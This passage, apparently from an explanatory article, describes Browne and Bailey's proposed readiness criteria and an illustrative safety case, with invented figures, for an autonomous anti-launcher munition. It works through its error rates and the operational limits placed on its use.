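Browne is a US Air Force test pilot, and Bailey teaches American intelligence staff at the National Intelligence University. They want to supplement the technology readiness level scale, which runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has worked successfully in real operations. They argue that an AI component could reach level 7 by working as a prototype in a realistic setting and still fail as soon as it receives input unlike its training data.

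Their framework adds five criteria, each with a minimum standard:

| Criterion | What it asks | What it might mean for the launcher hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to its commander's goals and limits? | It respects no-strike zones and ceasefires |
| Justified confidence | Do tests show that it works, and where it fails? | Error rates for each condition, including attempts to fool it |
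| Governance | Is someone responsible for it throughout its life? | Records of each version, monitoring, a way to stop it |
| Data readiness | Does the data cover the conditions of use? | Pictures of launchers in every season named in the claim |
| Human readiness | Can its users work with it properly? | Operators who know what it tends to confuse |

The framework's main advantage is that a good result on one criterion can't conceal a bad one on another. Browne and Bailey give the example of a vision system that works in laboratory light and fails at dusk. An examiner could discover this from the tests or from the training data, which would contain few pictures taken at dusk. Either way, the developers would learn what data to collect. Browne and Bailey also want an independent team to carry out the assessment.

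But they haven't tried the framework on a real weapon, and it isn't official policy. It sets no numerical thresholds, so two teams could examine the same munition and disagree about whether confidence in it was justified. It also allows a system to enter service with a criterion only partly met if the need is urgent and the shortfall is known. Such exceptions may be unavoidable in a war, but they are also how systems with weak evidence usually get approved.

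They suggest that engineers might prove mathematically that a weapon will not fire unless it has classified the target as hostile with more than 99% confidence. Such a proof would be useful, but it would rely on the software's own confidence score, which can be far too high, as it was in the experimental Air Force program. A weapon that followed the rule could still misclassify lorries as hostile and attack them.

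### A safety case for one munition

Browne and Bailey also suggest that every military AI component should come with an "AI safety case" before anyone deploys it. For the launcher hunter, in the mode where its software picks the target, the case would start from the claim at the beginning of this section and support each part of it separately. The results here are invented:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
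|---|---|---|
| It attacks fewer than 1% of other vehicles | 900 passes over lorries, buses and decoys, three on each of 300 flights, with two wrong choices | A common local vehicle that was missing from the trial |
| It misses fewer than 20% of launchers | 150 flights, each past one launcher, with 20 misses | New camouflage |
| Once locked on, it fails to hit less than 10% of the time | 29 live shots, all hits | Jamming or smoke that the trial left out |
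| It does at least as well as trained operators | The same scenes judged by operators with the same video and time | Operators who were new to the task |
| It stays within the stated conditions | Ordinary code that prevents attacks outside a set area and time | A failure of satellite navigation |

Most of the flights in the first two rows would carry the seeker on an ordinary aircraft, so they would use up no munitions. With a correlation of 0.2 between passes on the same flight, the 900 passes count as about 643 independent ones. Testers who have seen two errors need 628 to rule out a 1% error rate, so the munition narrowly meets the requirement. In the second row, a munition that missed 20% of launchers would do this well less than 3% of the time.

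A commander can also use these numbers to work out how often the munition might fail. If it only just met the claim, it would find 80% of launchers and hit 90% of those, so it might destroy only 72%. The 1% limit applies to each vehicle it passes. If it flew over 50 lorries on a busy road and its errors were independent, the chance that it would attack at least one could be as high as 39%. An official who read only "99% accurate" would probably not expect so high a chance of a mistaken attack.

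The project could tighten the limit to 0.1%, which would reduce the chance to about 5% but require thousands more passes. Or it could keep the present limit and get the same reduction by restricting the munition to areas where reconnaissance has found no more than five other vehicles. The second option requires much less testing, but it depends on recent reconnaissance, so the project would also need evidence about that reconnaissance.

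The table does not cover a launcher whose crew has surrendered, because the software cannot recognise surrender. The commander has to guard against attacking one, for instance by releasing the munition only on fresh intelligence and setting it to abort after 20 minutes. The safety case should state this limitation, name the officer responsible and say when the approval lapses. If the enemy introduces a new inflatable decoy during the first week of fighting, the first row of the table no longer holds, and the munition should stop choosing its own targets until testers have flown it against the decoy.
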